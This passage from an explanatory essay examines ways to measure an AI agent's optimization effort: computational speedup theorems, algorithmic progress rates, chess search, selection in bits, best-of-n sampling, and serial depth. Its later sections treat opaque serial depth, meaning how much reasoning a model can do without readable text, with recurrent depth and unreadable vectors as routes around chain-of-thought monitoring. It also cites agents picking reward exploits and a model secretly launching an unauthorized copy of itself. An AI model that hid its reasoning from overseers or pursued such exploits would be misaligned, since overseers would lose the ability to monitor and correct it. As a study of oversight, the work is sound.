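3. This process eventually crosses off any program that finishes within its allowance on infinitely many inputs. So a program i that really computes f must take more than h(x − i) steps on all but finitely many inputs.
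4. The obvious way to compute f is to run every program up to its allowance, and most of the time goes on the first few. But the process crosses off each program at most once. Beyond some input, it has dealt with all of the first u programs that it ever will, and the rest of those u no longer affect f.
5. A new program can therefore store a table of f up to that input and skip the first u programs from then on. Its longest run takes h(x − u) steps. Whatever program we start with, we can choose u large enough for the new program to win by the required margin.

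On input 5, for example, program 0 is allowed 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps and program 1 is allowed 65,536, so skipping just program 0 removes nearly all the work. In a full proof, h grows even faster, to allow for the extra steps needed to run one program inside another.

For such a function, there is no single amount of effort that the task requires. Whatever program we use as the standard, another takes less effort on nearly every input, by as wide a margin as we chose at the start. Better hardware doesn't change this. Hartmanis and Hopcroft note that whatever program we run on a fast computer, another program for the same function finishes sooner on a slow one.

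The functions in the proof are artificial, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that not all functions behave this way, so some tasks may still require a definite amount of computation. Van Emde Boas gives sorting as an example where a program can sensibly be called optimal, up to a modest factor. He also reports the objection that a program is worthless in practice if it is faster only on inputs too large for anyone to use.

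An agent could not construct the sequence of faster programs anyway. To build the faster program, it has to know how long a table to store, which depends on which of the first u programs the process will ever cross off. The process never crosses off some of them, and nobody can predict which. Blum proved that if R grows fast enough, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program for f and return one that is faster by R.

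### The fastest program with a proof

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, found a result that at first looks like the opposite of Blum's. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a single algorithm, M, that solves any formally specified problem nearly as fast as the best program that provably solves it. If p is a program with a proof that it is correct and that it runs within t(x) steps on input x, then M takes at most

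5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c

steps, where c and d depend on p but not on x. Nobody has to know p in advance.

M divides its time among three processes. The first gets 10% and goes through all possible proofs, listing every program that it finds a proof for, along with the proven time bound. The second gets another 10% and computes these bounds for the given input, using a time-sharing scheme related to Leonid Levin's universal search. The third gets the remaining 80% and runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up. Hutter rules out linear speedup, which he calls "cheating somewhat anyway", by measuring every program on one fixed universal machine.

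Matrix multiplication is an example. The textbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and Volker Strassen found one that takes about n²·⁸¹. If there is a method that takes only n² log n, and its correctness and running time can be proved, then M already takes at most about five times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even if no one ever discovers it.

However, c is at least 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹, where L is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of only 1,000 bits, about the length of one sentence, makes c more than 10³⁰². No physical computer could take that many steps, so M can't be used for an actual delivery round.

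The two theorems are compatible because M considers only programs with proofs of their correctness and running time. Suppose f is one of Blum's functions, with R growing much faster than any constant multiple. M computes f, so some program beats M by R on nearly all inputs. If that program had such proofs, M would come within a constant factor of it, a contradiction. So the program has no such proofs. It gives the right answers only because its table happens to be long enough, which the proof system cannot prove.

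One could therefore define the computation a task requires as the running time of the fastest program that provably solves it, up to a constant factor. This works for large inputs, but for inputs of ordinary size the additive constant is so large that the definition gives no useful bound.

### The same budget buys more each year

In practice, then, a designer has to deduct the steps an agent takes with its current algorithm from its compute budget, so the agent gains by finding a better algorithm. Suppose the brute-force agent could discover dynamic programming by using four billion operations on research. It would then use 39.9 million fewer operations per round, so after about 100 rounds it would have saved as many operations as the research took. From then on, it could search far larger problems with the same budget.

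Developers are already making AI systems more efficient in this way, though estimates of the rate differ widely. The research group Epoch AI found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to train a model to a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2-fold to 6-fold a year. For running a finished model, which is closer to an agent's thinking, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold a year after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

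Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tracks the models that reach each level of ability with the least training computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar method and gets estimates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median around 10×, but calls the method quite unreliable because there are so few models to compare. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI's Anson Ho gives a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Ho thinks that better training data accounts for much of the gain, so "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for it.

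Some of the disagreement comes from assuming that algorithms improve at a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with individual improvements removed. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale all the improvements they tested came to less than tenfold. Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has an advantage over the older LSTM networks that grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which is roughly the trend for notable models in 2023 and well below the largest runs. Ho cautions that this extrapolates from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude.

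The rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers, all with the same modern refinement. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over plain transformers stays at a factor of two.

If large runs gain the most, an agent on a small budget might improve more slowly than one would expect from the headline figures. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because their computing budgets kept growing, and that a lasting limit on computation could steer them towards methods that make better use of small runs. Penalising an agent for each step would give it the same incentive.

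Legal thresholds become outdated in the same way. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that regulators who restrict training by the amount of computation must keep lowering the limit as training a dangerous model takes less computation. The European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs dates from 2024. To catch models as capable as those it was written for, it would have to fall to about 10²⁴ by 2026 if efficiency improves threefold a year, or to 10²³ if it improves tenfold.

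In the stopping problem, an agent with a penalty of 0.02 per draw accepted the first plan worth more than 0.8. If better algorithms cut the steps needed to find and judge a plan to a third of the previous year's number, and the penalty per step stays the same, the penalty per draw falls to 0.00025 after four years. The agent then accepts only a plan worth more than about 0.98, and its average search grows from 5 draws to 45. If exploits make up the top millionth of plans, the chance of choosing one rises from 5 in a million to 45 in a million.

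The designer can offset this by tripling the charge per step every year, but only if efficiency also triples every year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the bar still reaches 0.98 after four years. If it only doubles each year, the charge becomes too high, the bar drops to 0.55, and the agent accepts almost half of the plans it draws.

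## Counting search steps and the selection they achieve

Faster code reduces the number of operations an agent needs to judge a plan, but it doesn't change how many plans the agent considers. The number of plans also seems closer to what people mean by trying hard. A designer might therefore penalize an agent for each plan it examines and ignore the operations used to judge it.

### Nodes in a search tree

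In chess, for example, each legal move leads to a new position, which allows further moves. These positions are the nodes of a branching structure called a search tree. Breadth is the number of moves the program follows from each node, and depth is how many moves it looks ahead, counting each side's moves separately. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 as a cautious estimate of the number of legal moves in an average position. At that breadth, a search four moves deep ends in 20⁴ = 160,000 positions.

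The program can skip most of the 160,000 final positions. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that another move loses a rook to one particular reply. It can reject that move without examining the other 19 replies, a method called alpha-beta pruning. In the best case, when the program always tries the strongest moves first, it examines 20² + 20² − 1 = 799 final positions. The move it picks is as good as the one an exhaustive search would pick.

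### What one node costs

Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, two of the strongest chess engines, use very different amounts of computation per node. Stockfish evaluates positions with a small neural network. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, which describes a processor benchmark based on the engine, explains that the design lets Stockfish update the network's largest layer incrementally and recalculate only the small layers in full. According to the Stockfish project, version 18 can search over 500 million positions a second on the highest-end hardware. Recent laptops search roughly 10 to 20 million.

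Leela runs a much larger network. Monroe and colleagues put one evaluation by their 191-million-parameter version at 7.6 billion FLOPs. In 2025, a forum user named Ferdy measured 8,749 nodes a second for Leela on a single RTX 3090 graphics card (*Leela Hardware Question*). Stockfish's best figure is about 57,000 times as high, though it comes from much stronger hardware. Even on a laptop, Stockfish examines one or two thousand times as many nodes a second as Leela did on that card.

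The engines are nevertheless fairly close in strength. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. On the Elo scale, a 208-point lead means an expected score of about 77%. Stockfish won the final of the 28th Top Chess Engine Championship by 57.5 to 42.5, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. Leela has finished ahead of Stockfish in three of the championship's side events.

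Stockfish thus searches thousands of times more nodes for a modest advantage. FLOPs give no better comparison, because most of Stockfish's arithmetic is fixed-point, which a strict FLOP count would omit. People who follow these engines also disagree about what equal resources would be. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, asked whether it was fair to give Stockfish 512 processor threads and Leela only eight graphics cards. One reply gave the total number of cores on the cards, 174,080, and another compared power ratings, 4,600 watts for the cards and 720 for the processors.

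Within a single engine, a node count works better. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small engine of Leela's type and measured its thinking in search visits, because faster hardware then finishes sooner instead of searching more. But there is no fixed exchange rate between this engine's nodes and Stockfish's. Braun played it against an older Stockfish with a set number of nodes on each side, and these pairings came out closest to even:

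| Searches by Braun's engine | Nodes for Stockfish | Score of Braun's engine | Stockfish nodes per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 48% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 45% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 52% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 53% | 2 |

A little of the fall may come from how Braun ran the two larger searches, which evaluated 4 and 16 positions at once, respectively. The engine then has to choose where to search next without the latest results. At 100 searches, evaluating 16 positions at once lowered its rating by about 235 points, although the number of nodes was the same.

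Extra nodes also add less and less to the engine's rating. Going from 100 searches to 1,000 raised the rating by 469 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 raised it by 137.

### Selection in bits

Ratings only apply to games. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a measure for any agent whose preferences we know, and it is the selection in bits that came up with the delivery round. We rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, count those at least as good as the one it achieved, and compare that with the total:

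bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits of selection. An agent that finds one of the thousand shortest delivery routes achieves at least 11.8 bits, and one that finds the shortest achieves 21.8.

Tim Tyler objected in the comments that this measure ignores the number of evaluations, the time and the resources used, so exhaustive search would usually count as the best algorithm. For example, all three delivery agents score the same despite their very different operation counts. A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's follow-up a month later, adds that the measure omits how many trials have to happen one after another.

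Yudkowsky partly anticipated this in the original post by separating power from intelligence. The bits measure power, and the bits divided by the resources used measure intelligence, which Yudkowsky defines as efficient optimization. Brute force uses about 1.8 million operations for each bit, and dynamic programming about 1,900. A designer who rewards the outcome and penalizes effort in the hope of getting a milder agent is selecting for intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense, because the agents that score best will tend to be those that get the most bits from each operation.

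One participant in a later discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, replied that the measure already accounts implicitly for the resources used. That is true where thinking too long spoils the outcome, for example if the van is still in the depot at noon. This implicit accounting doesn't help when thinking takes little time and few resources compared with what depends on it.

Shane Legg raised a different problem in the 2008 comments. He pointed out that a tiny target in an enormous space can be easy to find if the space has a simple structure, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find. For example, a lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10 billion combinations. Only one opens it, so opening it takes 33 bits of selection. Somebody trying combinations at random will need billions of tries, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right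 digit, 100 tries are enough.

The number of bits also depends on the starting set. If a dispatcher would only consider 100 sensible routes, picking the best of them counts as 6.6 bits, even if the same route counted as 21.8 bits before. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several proposals, makes this choice explicit by assuming a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

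### The best of n samples

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question, a scoring program ranks them, and the user gets the top one. This is a blind search with n nodes, and we can calculate how much selection it achieves. The usual measure is how far it moves the distribution of answers away from the model's own, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The move is at most

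ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from ranking each answer with a number u between 0 and 1, so that a single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The rank of the best of n answers then has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The distance moved is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen answers, or ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u). For the best of n, ln u averages −1/n, so the distance is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

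For n = 100, the limit is about 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats, and for n = 10,000 it is 8.2 nats. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability and the scorer rates yes higher. Even a million samples can't move the distribution by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because once the answer is almost always yes, more samples hardly change it. The formula is close to exact when each answer is so unlikely that samples rarely repeat.

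Selection can grow much faster if something guides the search. Suppose the scorer can judge unfinished answers, and the model writes its answer in ten equal parts, drafting ten versions of each part and keeping the best before starting the next. This produces as much text as writing ten complete answers. Picking the best of ten complete answers moves the distribution by at most 1.4 nats, but picking at every stage can move it by up to 14 nats. The practical gain is smaller than this limit suggests, but still large. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing block by block generally achieves a similar balance of reward and drift with about a tenth of the samples.

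Selection can also happen in advance, during training. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares a model that reinforcement learning has moved Δ nats from the original with best-of-n sampling at n = exp(Δ). At 10 nats, best-of-n sampling draws about 22,000 samples from the original model for each answer, while the trained model generates only one.

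### Better candidates under the same cap

A cap on nodes therefore limits selection only while the quality of the candidates stays the same. If the agent draws candidates blindly from some source, its total selection is roughly

bits already built into the source + log₂(number of candidates examined).

A cap of 100 nodes limits the last term to 6.6 bits but doesn't limit the other. Suppose again that exploits make up the top millionth of all plans. An agent that draws 100 plans from the whole range has a one in 10,000 chance of coming across an exploit. If its source improves until every proposal is among the best thousandth of plans, the chance rises to about 9.5%. If every proposal is among the best hundred-thousandth, one in ten is an exploit, and the agent is almost certain to come across one within its 100 nodes.

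Chess results give some idea of how much a better source helps. Braun also trained a smaller network, with about 470,000 parameters instead of 6.3 million, to imitate the full one. With 100,000 searches, the smaller network reached a rating of 2,873, about what the full network reached with 1,000. Monroe and colleagues replaced an older Leela network with theirs and gained over 100 points in matches at equal thinking time, even though each evaluation took fewer FLOPs than before (7.6 billion instead of 12.5 billion). Some of Stockfish's skill per node also comes from Leela. The Stockfish project trained version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored, and Stockfish's node count includes none of that work.

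An agent penalized for each node would gain by proposing fewer and better candidates, or by putting more computation into each. Under this penalty, a team with an engine like Stockfish would benefit from rebuilding it like Leela, searching thousands of times fewer nodes and using billions of operations on each. The agent in the stopping problem could improve its source of plans until the first draw was as good as the best of thousands used to be. It could also put a whole search inside one candidate. "Run the route finder and follow whatever it recommends" is a single plan, and a meter might record it as one node however many orders the route finder tries.

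### Search inside a network

Evaluating a single candidate can itself involve search. When a network evaluates a chess position, its layers may be comparing possible continuations, but a node counter counts the whole evaluation as one node. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in one of Leela's networks, which takes future moves into account within a single evaluation. They relied heavily on activation patching, which copies internal numbers from a network's run on one input into its run on another to see how the output changes.

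*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network also seems to consider several lines of play, and how it looks ahead varies a lot from position to position.

This is not enough to give a node count, because a single line seven moves deep contains seven positions, while two options at every move would make 254. The network can't be examining every legal move, because 20 options at each step would lead to 1.28 billion final positions. Even the larger network that Monroe and colleagues describe, with 7.6 billion operations, would have only about six per final position.

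Finding look-ahead inside a network also does not show that the look-ahead decides the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's learned priors, its tendencies to favour some moves over others, can override what the look-ahead finds. It also cites contrasting results from other tasks. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, while Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general algorithm.

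A network that chose plans by rules of thumb might examine no alternatives, so even a perfect count of its internal search steps would be zero, however good its choices were. Counting all the network's arithmetic operations would include any hidden search, but an ordinary feed-forward network performs about the same number of operations on every position, so the total would be the same whether it searched or not.

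## Total work and serial depth

Thousands of multiplications within one layer of a neural network can run at once, but each layer needs the output of the layer before it. A count of operations doesn't capture this dependence, so computer scientists describe a calculation with two numbers. Its work, W, is the total number of elementary operations. Its serial depth, D, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions in any order, so W is 7. D is also 7 if we add them one at a time, but it is 3 if we add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

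### The delivery agents in reverse order

Suppose each operation in the delivery round adds or compares two numbers. The brute-force agent can calculate all 3,628,800 round lengths at the same time. Each length is a sum of eleven legs, which takes 4 levels of pairwise addition. The agent then compares the lengths in pairs, keeps the shorter of each pair, and repeats until one is left. This takes another 22 levels, so the total depth is 26.

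Dynamic programming has to finish its entries for pairs of stops before it can start on sets of three, and so on up to the full set of ten. Each entry for a set of k stops takes one addition for each of its k − 1 candidates, all done in parallel, followed by rounds of pairwise comparisons to find the smallest sum. The stages have depths of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, which sum to 30. Adding the legs home and picking the shortest round trip takes another 5.

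| Agent | Work | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 39,916,799 | 26 |
| Dynamic programming | 40,989 | 35 |

Dynamic programming does about a thousandth of the work but has the longer chain, because it saves work by reusing earlier results, which must be computed first. With twenty stops, brute force takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than a trillion times as many as before, while its depth rises only to 67. Dynamic programming takes 189 million operations, with a depth of 89.

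Work and depth together determine roughly how long a calculation takes on p processors. The lecture slides *15 Work Span*, from Utrecht University, give a bound on each side:

max(W/p, D) ≤ time on p processors ≤ W/p + D.

The upper bound, known as Brent's theorem after Richard Brent, holds for any schedule that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready to run. *More Multithreaded algorithms* (Pollett, 2015) proves it by dividing the time steps into two kinds. In the first kind, all p processors are busy, and there can be at most W/p of these steps before the work runs out. In the second kind, at least one processor is idle, so the machine must be running every operation that is ready. Each of these steps shortens the longest remaining chain by one, so there are at most D of them.

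With one processor, dynamic programming is about 970 times as fast as brute force. With a million processors, it takes 35 steps and brute force takes at least 40. With 4.5 million, brute force finishes first.

Depth can depend on how somebody wrote the calculation down, just as work can. An expression such as a + b × (c + d × (e + …)) looks completely serial, because the innermost bracket has to come first. But Brent (1974), in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, showed that p processors can evaluate any arithmetic expression with n variables and constants in

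4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/p

steps, however deeply the brackets nest. For a million variables, the obvious method takes 999,999 steps in a row. Brent's method takes about 90 on a million processors.

### Problems that seem to need long chains

For some problems, nobody has found a rearrangement like Brent's. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a given network of logic gates on given inputs. We can evaluate the gates one by one, each after the gates that feed it, but we know of no general way to skip far ahead.

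Theorists treat a problem as efficiently parallel if it belongs to the class NC. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) defines NC as the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. The circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that a computer can solve it in polynomial time and that an efficiently parallel translation can turn every other polynomial-time problem into it. A fast parallel method for it would therefore give fast parallel methods for every polynomial-time problem.

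Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) orders complexity classes from constant-depth circuits up to hard counting problems. It notes that theorists conjecture each class to be strictly larger than the one below it, but have not proved this for any adjacent pair.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) assume the belief is true and apply it to machine learning. They call a problem inherently serial if no family of circuits with polynomial width and polylogarithmic depth can solve it. They hypothesize that many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, need more sequential steps, and that adding parallel computation won't be enough. One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that changes according to eight simple rules. Because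 the row can simulate any computer, predicting a cell far in the future seems to require computing the rows in between.

They also cite experimental evidence. On four mathematics benchmarks, a model did better by writing one long chain of reasoning than by taking a majority vote among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. In a simulated humanoid control task, a network with 8 layers of width 256 beat one with 4 layers of width 4,096, despite having roughly a hundredth as many connections. These results fit the hypothesis, but a majority vote is a weak way to use parallel computation, and picking the best answer with a good scoring program might have narrowed the gap on the mathematics benchmarks.

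Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument. A problem can be inherently serial in the worst case even when most instances found in practice have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough and take far fewer serial steps to compute. For problems that can't be solved in polynomial time, the main obstacle is the total work. Finding the shortest delivery route for any number of stops is probably such a problem, since every known exact method takes exponential work in the worst case. Brute force can have low serial depth there because it can try the possible orders of stops in parallel, but the number of orders makes the total work very large.

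### How far a model can think without writing

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through it has bounded serial depth however hard the question is. A model can exceed this limit by reasoning in writing. Each token it writes becomes input to its next pass, so a chain of dependent steps can continue across passes through text that people and monitoring programs can read.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose opaque serial depth as a measure of how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing anything down. It is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through a readable intermediate step. Engineers disagree about what a layer is, for example whether rescaling the numbers between two layers adds another, so counting layers would be simpler but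 less consistent.

The definition treats the network as a circuit. A gate can combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger, or it can apply a smooth function, possibly defined in pieces, to a single number. For a network with S parameters that computes the function f,

A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. Depth(f) is the minimum depth among all circuits that compute f and have size polynomial in S.

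Without the limit on circuit size, the minimum depth would be almost meaningless, because a lookup table can compute any function of n inputs with depth about n and size exponential in n. A system that reasoned through millions of steps about a short question would then count as shallow, because a lookup table could in principle hold all its answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

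1. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. This has depth 2.
2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four values by weights (depth 1), adds the products in pairs (depth 2), and again removes negative results (depth 1), for a depth of 4.
3. The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them, for a depth of 3.

The total depth is 9. The same network performs 47 operations.

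Finding the shallowest circuit equivalent to a large network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one equivalent circuit, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 for the model with about 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model does about 27 times as much work per token, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Adding n numbers in pairs takes a depth of about log₂ n, so making layers wider hardly increases the depth. Longer texts hardly increase it either, as each doubling of the length adds 8 to the smallest model's bound.

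If that model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest chain in the whole calculation can approach 4.5 million operations, but the model performs at most 4,490 of them in a row without producing a readable token. Some researchers have proposed feeding a model's internal vector directly into its next pass in place of a token. If we can't read the vectors, 1,000 such steps multiply the opaque depth by 1,000. An unreadable memory that persists between queries removes any fixed limit on opaque depth, because each query can continue from where the last one stopped.

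Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that automatically calculates an upper bound on serial depth. For Gemma 3, its results are about 28% above their hand calculations. The program gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its blocks, and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth. However, in later figures from the same program, the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B has a higher bound (21,235) than the larger Gemma 4 31B (13,750).

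### Which steps count as readable

The number depends heavily on which steps we treat as readable. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed a rule in September 2026. Under this rule, which Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out, an intermediate output counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
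- Developers have not added outputs whose meanings did not come from that training. Passing on internal vectors or invented tokens fails this condition.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data, for example as a code for its internal state.

A company can apply this rule before training a model, from the design and the training plan alone. But the rule does not test whether anyone can understand the model's written reasoning. If ordinary reinforcement learning turns that reasoning into gibberish, it still counts as readable and the measured depth stays the same.

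Sheffield and colleagues also use different gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and they allow at most 10²⁶ gates in a circuit. One such gate can do several of Google's steps at once, so the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model falls from 4,490 to 1,954. Because the bound depends on the choice of gates, they recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

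In one analysis of open-weight models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. A model that uses ten times as many parameters per token does about ten times as much work and is about 1.8 times as deep. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by the same measure. If companies keep increasing training computation fivefold a year and this pattern holds, depth will double every three or four years.

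A long chain can be trivial. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest open models, runs a repetitive rescaling procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 to the depth, for a total of about 12,200. But each run handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so the procedure can't contain hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might weight each chain by the amount of computation along it.

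Google's DiffusionGemma is a harder case because it starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 passes, rather than writing one token at a time. Each pass gives the next one both the current tokens and a set of vectors. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's opaque depth under two assumptions and compared it with that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model DiffusionGemma is based on.

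| Model | Are the states between passes readable? | Opaque serial depth, upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | does not apply | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma | No | 608,016 | 28.6 times |
| DiffusionGemma | Yes | 23,571 | 1.1 times |

The higher figure assumes the model runs all 48 passes. It usually stops after 12 to 16, so its depth would be about a third of that figure.

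To find out which assumption was better, Engels and colleagues restricted the vectors to information about a few likely tokens at each position. With only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens above the 3% threshold were readable guesses at the final text at or near the same position, but many of the eight most likely tokens were harder to interpret. This is good evidence for the lower figure in this model, though Engels and colleagues warn that other designs, or heavy training on outcomes alone, could make the vectors much harder to interpret. Under Redwood's rule, DiffusionGemma still counts as deep because the vectors are not tokens.

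The 48 passes may not give the model much more ability to reason in sequence. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed-size output, a well-trained diffusion model built on a constant-depth network can't solve inherently serial problems, even with unlimited passes. The theorem doesn't apply when the complexity of the output grows, so it may not cover models like DiffusionGemma. Even so, these depths are upper bounds on what a model could do in sequence.

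Opaque depth became a public issue in September 2026, when news reports claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth, a design that runs some layers repeatedly before producing a token. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models between GPT-4 and Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the usual rate of growth, depth would take several years to double.

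### A cap on work or a cap on depth

A cap on work also caps depth, because no chain of operations can be longer than the total number of operations. A cap on depth limits work only very loosely. With two-input operations, a calculation of depth D can use up to 2ᴰ − 1 operations to produce a single number, which is 67 million at depth 26 and 34 billion at depth 35. In the delivery round, a cap of 100,000 operations stops brute force but allows dynamic programming. A depth cap of 30 stops dynamic programming and allows brute force, even though brute force does nearly a thousand times as much work.

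Capping total work mainly restricts planning in which an agent tries many routes or samples thousands of answers and keeps the best. It still allows a long chain of reasoning. With 100,000 operations, an agent could develop one plan over 1,000 successive stages of 100 operations each, working out at each stage what might go wrong and adjusting the next. Sheffield and colleagues expect some of the actions that worry them most, such as secretly starting an unauthorized copy of a model inside a company, to require this kind of step-by-step development.

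Capping depth restricts planning in which each step depends on how the last one turned out. Theorists study such planning with Markov decision processes, models in which every action leads to a new situation and a reward with certain probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, which implies that low-depth circuits can't solve this planning problem in general if the usual conjectures in complexity theory hold. An agent could try to get around a depth cap by generating many complete histories at random and checking all their steps at the same time. Liu and colleagues note that the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the history. With two possibilities at each step, the agent would need about a million guesses for 20 steps, so the cap would barely restrict it, but about 10³⁰ for 100 steps, which is too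 many for any realistic hardware.

In a chess search four moves deep, with 20 legal moves in each position, alpha-beta pruning can cut the number of final positions evaluated from 160,000 to 799 in the best case, but it needs the result of one line before it can skip another. An agent penalized for total work would prune as much as possible, while one penalized for serial depth would have a reason to evaluate all 160,000 positions at once. Choosing among 20 moves takes five rounds of pairwise comparison, so the four levels of choice add only 20 to the depth.

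The stopping problem gives a similar result. With a charge of 0.02 per draw, the agent looks at five plans on average and takes the first one worth more than 0.8. If the charge is instead 0.02 per level of comparison, and the agent can draw and judge any number of plans at once, each extra level doubles the number of plans it can compare. The best size for a single batch is then 32 plans, and the best plan in the batch is worth 0.97 on average. If exploits are the top millionth of plans, the chance of choosing one rises from 5 in a million to 32 in a million. The agent also gains by acquiring more processors, as it would if charged for clock time. A group like the 10,000 agents behind OpenAI's fluid-flow proof would be charged little more than one agent working for the same number of hours.

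For mild optimization, a cap on work is better than a cap on depth, at least where extreme plans are found by wide search. A cap on opaque depth is more useful for oversight, because an agent that needs a longer chain than the cap allows can write out its intermediate steps, which is what its overseers want. The cap would also limit the harm from penalizing token use, since a model could move only a limited number of dependent steps from its text into a single pass.

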